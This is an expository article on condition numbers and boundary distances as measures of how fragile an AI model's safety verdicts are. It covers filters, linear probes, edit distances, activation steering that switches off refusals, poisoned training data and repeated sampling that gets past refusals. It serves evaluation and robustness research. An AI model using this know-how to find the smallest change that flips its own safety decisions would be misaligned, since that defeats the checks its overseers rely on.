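# Condition Numbers as a Measure of How Fragile a Model's Safety Decisions Are

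## Condition numbers, ill-posed problems and yes-or-no decisions

A safety decision is a discrete verdict that an AI system reaches about an input: refuse or answer, block or allow, flag or pass. The model usually computes a real-valued score first, and a threshold turns that score into one of two outcomes. For example, a filter that screens messages to a household chatbot might give each message a score between 0 and 1, higher for messages that look more dangerous, and block anything that scores 0.5 or more. If someone asks which cleaning products are unsafe to mix and the message scores 0.47, it goes through. With slightly different wording, the same question might have scored 0.52, and the filter would have blocked it.

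The margin is the gap between the score and the threshold, here 0.03. Inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, where arbitrarily small changes can flip the verdict. A decision is fragile if a small change to the input would reverse it. The margin alone does not determine how large that change must be, because it is measured in units of score, and the score may change quickly or slowly as the input changes.

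Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies computation with inexact numbers, has used the condition number as a measure of fragility since the 1940s. *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (Lezeau and Lotz, 2026) extends it by analogy to neural network classifiers. The analogy needs some care because the classical condition number applies to problems whose answers vary continuously, and it does not work for yes-or-no answers. Mathematicians have a modified version for yes-or-no problems, but it has a different basis from the original.

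### How much a problem magnifies an error

Alan Turing introduced the term "condition number" in 1948, in a paper on how errors spread when a computer solves linear equations. *Condition* (Bürgisser and Cucker, 2013) recounts that John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine reached similar results independently. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the input it works on is nearly always slightly off, and Turing wanted to know how much this error changes the answer.

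Think of a problem as a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ to an answer $f(x)$. Its condition number at $x$ is the worst-case factor by which a small relative change of the input is magnified in the output. "Relative" means in proportion to the size of the thing that changes: an error of 1 hardly matters in a million and ruins a value of one thousandth. Higham, in *What Is a Condition Number?*, gives the formal definition:

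$$\mathrm{cond}(f,x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\ \sup_{\|\Delta x\|\le \epsilon\|x\|}\ \frac{\|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)\|}{\epsilon\,\|f(x)\|}.$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a vector. To compute the condition number, we consider every change $\Delta x$ no larger than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the input, find the largest relative change this causes in the answer (the "sup"), and divide it by $\epsilon$. The condition number is the limit of this ratio as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. It depends on the input and the norm, so two people who measure size differently can get different condition numbers for the same problem.

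For a smooth function of one number, the formula reduces to $|x f'(x)/f(x)|$. The square root has condition number ½ everywhere, so a one percent error in the input becomes about half a percent in the output. The logarithm has condition number $1/|\log x|$, which is about 100 at $x=1.01$, so raising 1.01 by a tenth of a percent raises its logarithm by about ten percent. Numerical analysts call a problem ill-conditioned where the condition number is large and ill-posed where it is infinite, as it is for the logarithm at $x=1$. With a condition number of 100, the result can have roughly two fewer accurate decimal digits than the input, even if every step of the calculation is exact.

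In practice the steps are not perfect either. What the user cares about is the forward error, the distance between the computed answer and the true one, and this is awkward to find because nobody has the true answer. James Wilkinson developed a way round the difficulty in the 1950s and 1960s, which Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, explains. Take the computed answer $y$ and look for the smallest change to the data that would make $y$ exactly right. The size of that change is the backward error:

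$$\eta(y)=\min\{\,\epsilon:\ y=f(x+\Delta x),\ \|\Delta x\|\le\epsilon\|x\|\,\}.$$

Suppose a program returns 0.01 as the logarithm of 1.01. The true value is about 0.00995. But 0.01 is the exact logarithm of 1.01005, so the result is right for an input that differs from the intended one by five parts in a hundred thousand. That is the backward error. The forward error is about half a percent, a hundred times as large, and a hundred is the condition number. The general rule, for small errors, is

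$$\text{forward error}\ \lesssim\ \text{condition number}\times\text{backward error}.$$

The rule attributes error partly to the problem and partly to the algorithm. *On the Condition of Numerical Problems and the Numbers that Measure It*, a draft chapter of the Bürgisser and Cucker book, stresses that condition is a property of the problem at a given input, whatever algorithm one uses. Whether the backward error is small on every input depends on the algorithm. An excellent algorithm can therefore return a poor answer to an ill-conditioned problem, and replacing the algorithm will not help much. The same distinction applies to rounding inside a neural network.

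### The distance to the nearest singular matrix

Turing's case was the linear system $Ax=b$, with a square matrix $A$ and an unknown vector $x$. Such a matrix is singular if it sends some nonzero vector to zero. The system then has either no solution or infinitely many, and extra precision is no remedy. For a nonsingular matrix the condition number is

$$\kappa(A)=\|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|,$$

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. A matrix turns the unit ball into an ellipsoid, and the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are its singular values; $\kappa(A)$ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. People call this "the condition number of $A$", which Diniz (2017), in *Condition number and matrices*, considers a slightly misleading habit, since a condition number belongs to a problem. Here the problem is inverting $A$, or solving $Ax=b$ when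 $A$ is the uncertain part. Multiplying a fixed $A$ by a vector is another problem and has another condition number.

So far $\kappa(A)$ measures sensitivity. The Condition Number Theorem gives it a second, geometric meaning. Write $\Sigma$ for the set of singular matrices and $d(A,\Sigma)$ for the distance from $A$ to the nearest of them. Then

$$\kappa(A)=\frac{\|A\|}{d(A,\Sigma)}.$$

The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ shows both meanings of the condition number. It leaves the first coordinate of a vector unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.01. Its norm is 1, and the nearest singular matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, at distance 0.01, so the condition number is $1/0.01=100$. The same matrix also shows sensitivity. With $b=(0,\,0.01)$, the solution is $x=(0,1)$. Changing the entry 0.01 to 0.011 is a change of only 0.1% relative to the matrix norm, but it changes the solution by about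 9%, to $(0,\,0.909)$. Lowering the entry from 0.01 to 0 makes the second equation $0\cdot x_2=0.01$, which has no solution.

Diniz proves in a few lines that the distance equals $1/\|A^{-1}\|$, and the theorem follows immediately. Let $E$ be any singular matrix and $x$ a nonzero vector with $Ex=0$. Then $Ax=(A-E)x$, so $x=A^{-1}(A-E)x$, and taking norms gives $1\le\|A^{-1}\|\,\|A-E\|$. Every singular matrix is therefore at least $1/\|A^{-1}\|$ away from $A$. One lies at exactly this distance because $A$ multiplies lengths by $1/\|A^{-1}\|$ in the direction it shrinks the most, and a perturbation of that size can map that direction to zero. Geometrically, the perturbation flattens the ellipsoid along its shortest axis.

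Cucker (2014), in *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff*, credits James Demmel with systematically investigating whether this relation is peculiar to matrices. In 1987 Demmel found the same relation, sometimes as an equality and sometimes only as a bound, for eigenvalues and eigenvectors, the zeros of polynomials and a design problem in control engineering. He explained the relation by how fast the condition number $\kappa$ grows as the data change. In these problems, the length of the gradient of $\kappa$ lies between $m\kappa^2$ and $M\kappa^2$ for some constants $m$ and $M$, or satisfies at least one of the two bounds.

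A little calculus turns this into a distance. The gradient of $1/\kappa$ has length $\|D\kappa\|/\kappa^2$, which then lies between $m$ and $M$. Along the path of steepest descent, $1/\kappa$ falls at a rate of at least $m$, and along any path it falls at a rate of at most $M$. The distance to the nearest ill-posed problem, where $1/\kappa$ reaches zero, is therefore at least $1/(M\kappa)$ and at most $1/(m\kappa)$. The condition number is attractive as a warning sign because it measures only how sensitive the answer is at the current data, yet gives an estimate of how far away the problem becomes ill-posed.

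The link between ill-conditioning and nearness to an ill-posed problem does not hold for every problem or every way of measuring change. *Ill-Conditionedness Needs Not Be Componentwise Near to Ill-Posedness for Least Squares Problems* (Rump, 1999) considers componentwise perturbations, which change each matrix entry by at most a small percentage of its value. This restriction makes sense when zeros are exact and small entries are known to the same relative precision as large ones. Under componentwise changes, $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ has condition number 1 instead of 100, and making it singular takes a 100 percent change in one diagonal entry.

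In that example sensitivity and distance still agree, and Rump cites his own earlier proof that for square matrices they always do, up to a factor proportional to the size of the matrix, provided one first rescales the columns in the best possible way. For rectangular matrices the agreement fails. Consider

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\-1&1&1\\0&1&\varepsilon\\-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with a small nonzero $\varepsilon$, and the least squares problem of finding the $x$ that brings $Ax$ closest to a given $b$. For $b=(1,0,0,0)$, alter the bottom right entry, which is 1, by a tiny fraction. Rump's formula shows the first component of the solution changing by roughly $5/(3\varepsilon)$ times that fraction. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, one part in a hundred thousand becomes 1.7 percent, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the magnification as bad as one likes.

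The matrix is extremely sensitive but, contrary to the pattern Demmel had found, it is not close to an ill-posed problem. The least squares problem becomes ill-posed only if the three columns of $A$ become linearly dependent, which requires every 3×3 block of the matrix to become singular. The determinant of the top block is a single product of three entries, and changing each entry by less than 100 percent cannot make that product zero. The matrix is therefore as far from ill-posedness as this measure of distance allows.

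In Rump's example, a large componentwise condition number does not imply that an ill-posed problem is nearby, although a small one still guarantees that the nearest is far away. Rump also showed that the failed implication holds, with a looser constant, if no entry of the matrix is zero and the entries have similar magnitudes, because componentwise changes then behave much like changes measured by the norm of the whole matrix. If changes are measured by that norm, the implication holds in his example too, because setting $\varepsilon$ to zero is a small change and destroys the rank. The link between sensitivity and distance therefore depends on both the problem and the class of perturbations, and anyone who wants to use it has to prove it for that pair.

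### When the answer is yes or no

For a yes-or-no decision there is no such link to prove, because the condition number can only be zero or infinity. Cucker shows this by applying the definition of the condition number to a function $\varphi$ with finitely many possible values. If $x$ lies off the boundary between two answers, every sufficiently small change leaves the answer the same, so the numerator and the condition number are both zero. If $x$ lies on the boundary, arbitrarily small changes can shift the answer by a fixed amount, and dividing that amount by an $\epsilon$ that tends to zero gives infinity.

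In the chatbot filter, a message with a score of 0.4999 and a message with a score of 0.01 would both have condition number zero, although the first may be one typing error away from a block. The classical condition number misses this difference because taking the limit removes information about how small a change must be to leave the decision unaffected. Cucker calls the quantity "of little use" for such problems.

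The model's score is continuous and has a well-defined condition number, but that number does not account for the decision threshold. A score that barely reacts to the input can still cross a threshold of 0.5 after a small change if it starts just below it, while a more sensitive score can start too far below for any small change to flip the decision. Predicting a flip therefore requires both the score's sensitivity and its distance from the threshold (the margin). The sensitivity must also hold all the way to the threshold, but the condition number is defined as a limit and describes only the starting point.

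James Renegar's repair, from the 1990s, was to drop sensitivity and keep the distance. Renegar worked on linear programming, the problem of finding the best point that satisfies a list of linear constraints. Before one can look for the best point there is a yes-or-no question: does any point satisfy all the constraints? The requirements $x\ge 1$ and $x\le 1.01$ have common solutions, but lower the 1.01 by slightly more than 0.01 and they have none. With $x\le 500$ in place of $x\le 1.01$ the answer is the same "yes" and much safer. Renegar's condition number captures the difference by taking the right-hand side of the Condition Number Theorem as a definition. For data $d$,

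$$C(d)=\frac{\|d\|}{\text{distance from } d \text{ to the nearest ill-posed data}}.$$

In the full linear programming version, the distance is to the nearest data for which either the program or its dual (a companion problem built from the same numbers) has no feasible point. *Incorporating Condition Measures into the Complexity Theory of Linear Programming* (Renegar, 1995) describes such measures as reflecting how accurate the data must be for the computation to reach its goal. Cucker's phrase for defining condition by this distance is "to impose a CNT" (Condition Number Theorem).

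Backward error also makes sense for verdicts. The backward error of the *wrong* verdict is the smallest relative change to the input that would make that verdict right. This is the distance to the boundary divided by the size of the input, or $1/C$. So if an algorithm's output is always the exact verdict for some input within a relative distance $\eta$ of the true one, and $\eta$ is smaller than $1/C$, the verdict is correct. The old rule bounded the size of an error, but a verdict is either right or wrong, so here the condition number gives a limit on $\eta$ below which no error can occur. "Correct" means faithful to the function $\varphi$. If the filter's threshold is badly placed, a large distance to the boundary only means that a bad verdict is stable.

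A condition number is also less informative for decisions than for matrices. For matrices, sensitivity and distance are defined separately and a theorem shows that they are equal, so each is evidence about the other. For decisions, the link holds by definition, so saying that a verdict has a high condition number only means that it lies near the boundary. Whether the number predicts anything useful, such as errors, running time or how easily an adversary succeeds, has to be shown separately for each application.

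A yes-or-no problem can sometimes have a real Condition Number Theorem. Cucker gives the example of deciding whether a system of homogeneous linear inequalities has a nonzero solution. In 1980 Jean-Louis Goffin analysed the running time of an algorithm for finding such a solution, using a quantity that measures by how wide a margin the best solution satisfies the inequalities. Other researchers later extended this quantity to systems without solutions. They proved that it equals a norm divided by the distance to the boundary between solvable and unsolvable systems. This relation had to be proved because the quantity came from the analysis of an algorithm and was not defined as a distance.

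In another example from the same paper, researchers have decided whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution using a condition number that is infinite on the boundary between yes and no, but also at some systems far from it. Cucker concludes that no single condition number suits all purposes. In his formal theory, he therefore defines a decision problem as a set of yes-instances together with a condition number, so the same yes-or-no question with a different condition number counts as a different problem.

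Ordóñez and Freund (2003) give an example of a separate demonstration of usefulness in *Computational Experience and the Explanatory Value of Condition Measures for Linear Optimization*. By then a large theory connected Renegar's number to the running time of algorithms, but hardly anybody knew what values it took on real problems. Ordóñez and Freund computed it for NETLIB, a standard collection of industrial and academic linear programs. It was infinite for 71 percent of them, so it could not rank those problems against one another. Commercial solvers simplify a problem before solving it, however, and after this preprocessing the share fell to 19 percent. Among the 72 preprocessed problems with a finite value, the logarithm of the condition number accounted for 42 percent of the variation in the number of iterations the solver needed, more than any other measure they tried.

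That is respectable for a quantity defined without reference to a solver, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. It is also an average over a collection of problems, and the condition number of a single problem can depend heavily on how the problem is written. Ordóñez and Freund wrote a two-variable linear program in two equivalent ways. In the first version, the upper and lower limits on the variables entered as ordinary constraints. In the second, new nonnegative variables absorbed the limits. The first version had a condition number of 171,200 and the second 445, because the two versions differed in which numbers counted as data, and therefore in which changes the distance took into account. The same choice arises for a message to a chatbot, since one can measure a change to it in characters, in words, or in the vectors of numbers that the model computes from them.

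## Defining the condition number of a safety decision

Lezeau and Lotz carry Renegar's idea, dividing size by distance, over to classifiers. Their classifier computes a score $F_j(x)$ for every possible label $j$ and returns the label with the highest score. Write $\Sigma$ for the set of inputs at which two or more labels tie for the highest score. The condition number of the decision at $x$ is

$$C(x)=\frac{\|x\|}{\mathrm{dist}(x,\Sigma)},$$

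where $\mathrm{dist}(x,\Sigma)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest tie. A value of 50 means that a change of 2 percent of the input's size is enough to reach a tie. If there are no ties anywhere, the distance counts as infinite and the condition number as zero. Ties between losing labels do not matter. A filter with one score and one threshold also fits the definition, because we can treat the threshold as a second score that has the same value for every input.

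The formula gives the distance to a tie, but an evaluator wants to know the distance to a different verdict. If the scores are continuous, the first label's lead must shrink to zero somewhere on any path from an input with one label to an input with another, so no change smaller than $\mathrm{dist}(x,\Sigma)$ can flip the decision.

However, a tie need not lead to a flip. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the score for "block" exceeds the score for "allow" by $x^2$. The two scores tie at $x=0$, but "block" scores higher on both sides. The input $x=1$ is at distance 1 from a tie, yet no change flips its label. Lezeau and Lotz exclude such cases by requiring that the gradient of the difference between two scores be nonzero wherever the scores are equal. In the example, the gradient is $2x$, which is zero at the tie. Under this regularity condition, the difference changes sign as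 the input crosses the tie, so inputs with a different label lie arbitrarily close to every point of $\Sigma$. $\mathrm{dist}(x,\Sigma)$ is then the size of the smallest change that flips the label. Strictly, it is the limit of such sizes, because neither label scores higher at the tie itself. If nobody has checked the condition, the distance is still a lower bound on the size of change needed.

### A linear probe, worked through

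A linear probe is a classifier that computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ from a vector $x$ of a model's internal activations, the values the model computes on the way to its output. It might flag a request as harmful when the score is positive. Real probes use thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and $x=(3,4)$. The score is $9+16-5=20$, so the probe flags the request.

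A change $\delta$ in the activations alters the score by $w\cdot\delta$, which is at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|=5\|\delta\|$ in absolute value. Removing all 20 points therefore takes a change of length at least 4. A step of length 4 directly against $w$ does it: it leads to $(0.6,\,0.8)$, where the score is $1.8+3.2-5=0$. In general

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,\Sigma)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|},$$

here $20/5=4$. The length of $x$ is 5, so the condition number is $5/4=1.25$. The activations would have to change by 80 percent of their length before the verdict was in doubt.

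This calculation uses Euclidean length. Under the maximum norm, the size of a change is the largest change in any one coordinate. If each coordinate may move by up to $t$, the score can move by up to $(3+4)t=7t$, so the distance to the boundary is $20/7$, or about 2.86, and the nearest tie is at $(1/7,\,8/7)$. The size of $x$ in this norm is 4, and the condition number is 1.4. If we instead add up the sizes of the changes over all coordinates, the shortest way to the boundary changes only the coordinate with the larger weight, from 4 to −1, a distance of 5.

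These differences are modest in two dimensions but grow with the number of coordinates. For a probe with 4,096 weights of equal size, the distance in the maximum norm is 64 times smaller than the Euclidean distance. Each distance is correct for a different attacker. The maximum norm fits one who can change every coordinate slightly, and the Euclidean norm fits one whose total change is limited.

Multiplying the score by 10 gives $w=(30,40)$ and $b=-50$. The margin rises from 20 to 200 and the length of $w$ from 5 to 50, so the distance is still 4. Softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, also changes margins without moving any ties. Margins from two models are therefore not comparable, but distances are if both models take the same inputs and the evaluator uses the same norm.

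### Relative to what?

Dividing by $\|x\|$ makes the condition number independent of the units. If we record the activations in units a tenth as large, $x$ becomes $(30,40)$ and the distance becomes 40, but the ratio is still 1.25.

The ratio depends on where the origin is. If we add 100 to both coordinates of every input and change $b$ to −705, every input keeps its old score. Our input is now $(103,104)$. Its distance to the boundary is still 4, so the decision is exactly as fragile as before, but its length is now about 146.4, which raises the condition number from 1.25 to about 36.6.

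In the original coordinates, the condition number is also misleading at zero. The input $(0,0)$ has a score of −5 and lies at distance 1 from the boundary, while $(3,4)$ lies at distance 4. Because the size of $(0,0)$ is 0, its condition number is 0, the best possible value. Ranking the two inputs by condition number would therefore wrongly place $(0,0)$ as the less fragile one.

Numerical analysts seldom have this problem, because a computer's rounding error is roughly proportional to the size of the number being rounded, which makes zero a natural reference point. Activations often have no natural zero, because an engineer can add a constant vector to one layer's activations and subtract it before the next layer without changing any output.

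Lezeau and Lotz also define a local condition number, which makes the reference point explicit:

$$C_p(x)=\frac{\|x-p\|}{\mathrm{dist}(x,\Sigma)}.$$

In the example, if $p$ moves with the data from $(0,0)$ to $(100,100)$, the value stays at 1.25. A sensible choice for $p$ is the average activation over ordinary messages. The condition number then measures how far the input is from the typical message, relative to its distance from the nearest point where the decision flips. Lezeau and Lotz use $p$ as the centre of a cloud of random inputs and bound the probability that such an input has a large condition number.

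In most safety work, the plain distance is the better measure to report. An attacker's budget is usually in absolute units, such as a number of characters or brightness levels, and does not grow with the size of the input. The relative version is right when the expected error grows with the input, as rounding error does.

Renegar's condition number similarly depends on how a problem is described, as Ordóñez and Freund's two versions of one linear program showed. The Grassmann condition number avoids this by measuring distances between linear subspaces rather than matrices, so it is the same for every matrix that describes a given subspace. Peña and Roshchina (2018), in *On the Grassmann condition number*, prove that Renegar's number is at least the Grassmann number and at most the Grassmann number times the condition number of the chosen matrix. The choice of matrix can therefore inflate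 the result only by a known factor. Lezeau and Lotz give no such bound for classifiers, so a reported value should be accompanied by its norm, origin and space. Malajovich and Shub (2018), in *A Theory of NP-Completeness and Ill-Conditioning for Approximate Real Computations*, take much the same position on decision problems in general, and prescribe no metric because the natural distance varies with the context.

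### Changing the training data is another problem

Linear classifiers have an older condition number, which belongs to the task of training them. Suppose we want a probe without the offset $b$, one that gives positive scores to harmful examples and negative scores to harmless ones. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ for a harmful example $x_i$ and $-1$ for a harmless one, and put $a_i=y_ix_i$. We then need a vector $w$ with $w\cdot a_i>0$ for every $i$. This is a system of linear inequalities, as Ramdas and Peña (2014), in *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins*, point out, and so it falls under the theory that Goffin began. The best normalized margin is

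$$\rho=\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \min_i\ \frac{w\cdot a_i}{\|a_i\|},$$

and the Goffin–Cheung–Cucker condition number is $1/|\rho|$. Because $w$ has length one, multiplying the score by 10 has no effect here. The margin $\rho$ is positive if some $w$ separates the examples, and it is zero for the ill-posed training sets, which lie on the border between separable and inseparable.

Dennis Cheung and Felipe Cucker proved the distance theorem for such systems. When all examples have length one, it means that $|\rho|$ is the smallest $r$ for which moving every example by at most $r$ can make the training set ill-posed. Bürgisser and Amelunxen (2008), in *Robust Smoothed Analysis of a Condition Number for Linear Programming*, describe the same condition number geometrically. The vectors $a_i$ are points on a sphere, and $\alpha$ is the angular radius of the smallest round cap that contains them all. The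 condition number is $1/|\cos\alpha|$, which becomes infinite when the cap is a hemisphere.

For unit-length examples and the best $w$, $\rho$ is also the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Even so, the two condition numbers can be very different for a new input.

Suppose a probe is trained on two examples, a harmful one at $(0.01,\,1)$ and a harmless one at $(-0.01,\,1)$. The best $w$ is $(1,0)$, the margin is about 0.01, and the condition number of the training problem is about 100. A new request at $(1,0)$ has decision condition number 1. It lies at distance 1 from the boundary, so no change to the request smaller than 1 can flip the verdict. But if the harmful example moves 0.02 to the left and the harmless one 0.02 to the right, training produces $w=(-1,0)$, and the probe classifies the same request as harmless.

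A decision can also be fragile when the training problem is well conditioned. With training examples at $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(-0.6,\,0.8)$, the margin is 0.6 and the condition number of the training problem is only about 1.7, yet a request at $(0.01,\,1)$ has a decision condition number of about 100. Evaluators therefore need the Goffin–Cheung–Cucker number if they are worried about poisoned or noisy training data, and $C(x)$ or the boundary distance if they are worried about what users type into a finished system.

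### Which space to measure in

So far the input has been a vector of real numbers. A message to a chatbot is a string of characters, which the model turns into tokens (short chunks of text), then into one vector per token, and then into activations at each layer. One can measure the distance to a flip at any of these stages. The choice of stage affects which changes count as small, but not the verdict on the original message.

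**Text.** The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that it is a metric on text, where the usual norms do not directly apply. One can also count edits in tokens or allow only some kinds of edit. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines edit distance for any chosen set of operations and observes that it need not be symmetric. For example, deleting two words turns "do not reply" into "reply", but deletions alone cannot turn "reply" into "do not reply". For an attacker who can only append text to a prompt, the right set would contain only insertions.

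A user can type any of these changes, so the result is the number of edits a user must make to get a different verdict. But the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "How do I make a comb?" is one substitution away from "How do I make a bomb?", and a good filter should give them different verdicts, so a small edit distance can be desirable. Translating the second question into French changes nearly every character but not the request, so a large edit distance does not protect against paraphrase.

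Text also has no arbitrarily small changes. Two different strings are at least one edit apart, so we can't define the boundary as the place where arbitrarily small changes flip the verdict. Defining $\Sigma$ as the set of messages that score exactly 0.5 doesn't work either, because there are only finitely many strings of a given length and perhaps none of them has that score. $\Sigma$ would then be empty, and under Lezeau and Lotz's convention every message would have condition number zero, including one that scores 0.4999. Cucker also assigns purely discrete data the lowest condition number his theory allows, which is 1, because a computer can handle such data without rounding. This is reasonable for studying rounding errors, but it doesn't measure how easily a person could change the verdict by rewriting the message.

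The remedy is to ignore ties and define the boundary distance of a text as the smallest number of edits that changes the verdict, which is always at least 1. The natural size of a string is its edit distance from the empty string, which is its length. If one edit flips the verdict on a 40-character message, the condition number is 40. Adding 3,960 harmless characters raises the condition number to 4,000 if one edit still flips the verdict. The padding hasn't made the verdict any easier for the user to flip, so the plain distance is again the better measure.

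**Embeddings.** A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, the token's embedding. Vectors can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the original definition works again. But the table has finitely many rows, so almost every vector near an embedding corresponds to no token. Allowing these vectors can only shorten the distance to a flip. A large distance in embedding space therefore means that real text must also change by at least that much to flip the verdict, but when the distance is small, the nearest flip may be at a vector that no text produces.

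Even a large distance is useful only after it is converted into edits, and the conversion can fail badly. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives an example involving a common verification method, which encloses the permitted inputs in a box with one interval for each coordinate. If a user may replace any one character, the intervals at every position must be wide enough for the whole alphabet. But the box lets all positions vary at once, so it contains every string of that length. For a message of 50 lower-case letters, 1,250 strings are one substitution away, but the box contains more than $10^{70}$. Verifiers have avoided this by permitting only replacements from a short list of synonyms. The box cannot represent insertions or deletions, because they change the number of vectors.

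**Hidden activations.** The linear probe worked in this space. A small change here means adding a short vector to the model's internal state while it runs. Researchers do this in activation steering, choosing the vector's direction to produce an effect such as switching off refusals. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt can produce the same internal state as steering. In networks with smooth activation functions, the gap between a steered activation and the activation of some other prompt is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero, so a model with randomly initialized weights has no chance of an exact match. This remains true after finitely many training steps.

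The result covers both random steering vectors and the usual kind, computed as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. One can construct a vector that exactly matches another prompt's activation at one token, but the two sequences almost surely diverge at the next. Mishra and colleagues picture the activations of real prompts as a countable set of points, with holes everywhere else.

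A small boundary distance in activation space therefore shows that someone with access to the model's internals can easily flip the decision. It is not evidence either way about whether a user can flip it with a prompt. The theorem doesn't settle this because it concerns only exact matches. A countable set can come arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do among the real numbers, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how near steered activations come to those of real prompts. A user also doesn't need to reproduce the steered state, since any prompt whose activations lie on the other side of the boundary will flip the decision. To learn whether prompts can do this, an evaluator also has to measure how far real rewordings move the activations. A rewording that moves them by less than the boundary distance cannot flip the decision.

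**Image pixels** come closest to what the definition assumes. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so the smallest change is one level, and anyone who uploads a file can set each pixel to any level. The boundary distance is the smallest change an uploader needs to make to flip the decision. Someone who holds a printed picture up to a camera has much less control, so for them it is only a lower bound on the change needed.

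The choice of norm matters in practice for images. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) compared two condition numbers for an image classifier with the sizes of successful attacks. Both measure how sensitive the output is, without using the distance to the boundary. The first measures a change relative to the size of the whole image. The second measures each pixel's change relative to that pixel's own value, so a pixel with value zero cannot change at all. More sensitive images should need smaller attacks, so the condition number should correlate negatively with attack size. The pixel-by-pixel number was less useful than the whole-image one, with correlations of only −0.33 and −0.34 for two kinds of attack.

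### When the refusal itself is random

A chatbot usually refuses a request in the text of its reply, which it generates partly at random. At each step, the model draws the next token from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The model can therefore refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or fully complied. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received more than one verdict over the 20 runs. At temperature 1.0 alone, the verdict varied across the five seeds for 13 to 24 percent of prompts.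 At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, it still varied for 5 to 12 percent, partly because graphics processors do not always round the same way and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

"The decision at $x$" is then not a function of $x$, and it has no boundary. The probability of a refusal is such a function, though. Fix the temperature and the other sampling settings, and let

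$$q(x)=\Pr(\text{the model refuses } x).$$

Given a threshold $\tau$, the model's decision is "refuse" if $q(x)\ge\tau$. The decision boundary is the set where $q(x)=\tau$, and the boundary distance is the distance from $x$ to that set. For text, the boundary distance is the smallest number of edits that takes $q$ across $\tau$. In embedding or activation space, $q$ varies continuously as long as the temperature is positive and the sampler does not cut off unlikely tokens, so it can be used like any other score. At temperature zero, $q$ jumps between 0 and 1.

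A threshold of $\tau=0.5$ gives the majority verdict, which is natural for a model that answers each request once but too low if users can try again. If a model refuses a prompt 90 percent of the time, the probability that it fails to refuse at least once in 20 independent attempts is 88 percent. At a refusal rate of 99 percent, that probability is 18 percent. The threshold should therefore depend on how many attempts the deployment allows, and a decision far from the boundary at $\tau=0.5$ may be on the wrong side of the boundary at $\tau=0.99$.

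The definition must also specify what counts as a refusal. One of Larsen's prompts, a request for a copyrighted passage, drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. The refusal rate is 50 percent, or 85 percent if partial answers count as refusals, and these rates fall on opposite sides of a 0.8 threshold. The results also depend on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, verdicts changed on 32 percent of prompts with one judge model and 27 percent with another. In practice, $q$ is the probability that a particular judge classifies the reply as a refusal.

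We have to estimate $q$ from repeated runs, which is hardest near the boundary. Ten refusals in 20 runs at the same settings are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 0.7. Telling a rate of 0.51 from a threshold of 0.50 takes around 10,000 runs, but a few are enough when the rate is far from the threshold. Larsen found that for Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from three samples per prompt matched the verdict from the full set more than 97 percent of the time at low temperatures, but only about 95 percent at higher temperatures.

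Finally, randomness in the replies and nearness to the boundary are different properties. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 60 percent of the time and refuses every variation within 30 edits at the same rate. With $\tau=0.5$, the decision is "refuse" and its boundary distance is more than 30, but the model still answers the original prompt 40 percent of the time. An evaluator who reports the boundary distance of such a decision should also report $q(x)$.

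## Finding the distance to the decision boundary

For a linear probe, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. Deep networks have no such formula, so an evaluator has to search for a nearby input that flips the decision, estimate the distance to the nearest one, or prove that there is none within some radius.

Any input that flips the decision proves an upper bound on the distance. If a change of length 3 turns "block" into "allow", the boundary is at most 3 away. A certificate is a lower bound, which requires a proof that no change up to a given size flips the decision. Finding a flip doesn't provide a certificate, because a smaller change that nobody has tried might also flip the decision. A search that finds no flip doesn't prove either bound.

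The methods that need little compute give only upper bounds on the distance or estimates of it. An upper bound can overstate the decision's robustness but never understate it, and the estimates often overstate it too.

### One gradient

Write $g(x)$ for the score minus its threshold, or for the winning score minus its closest rival, so that the boundary is where $g$ is zero. The gradient $\nabla g(x)$ points in the direction in which $g$ rises fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. If the slope stayed the same all the way to the boundary, the distance would be

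$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

This first-order estimate requires one evaluation of the model and one backward pass to compute the gradient. It is exact for a linear probe.

Dividing $\|x\|$ by the estimated distance gives $\|x\|\,\|\nabla g(x)\|/|g(x)|$, an estimate of the decision condition number. This is also the classical condition number of $g$ at $x$, by the general formula in *What Is a Condition Number?*. The classical number is informative about the decision because $g$ is the score minus the threshold. For the probe in the previous section, the formula gives $5\cdot 5/20=1.25$, as before.

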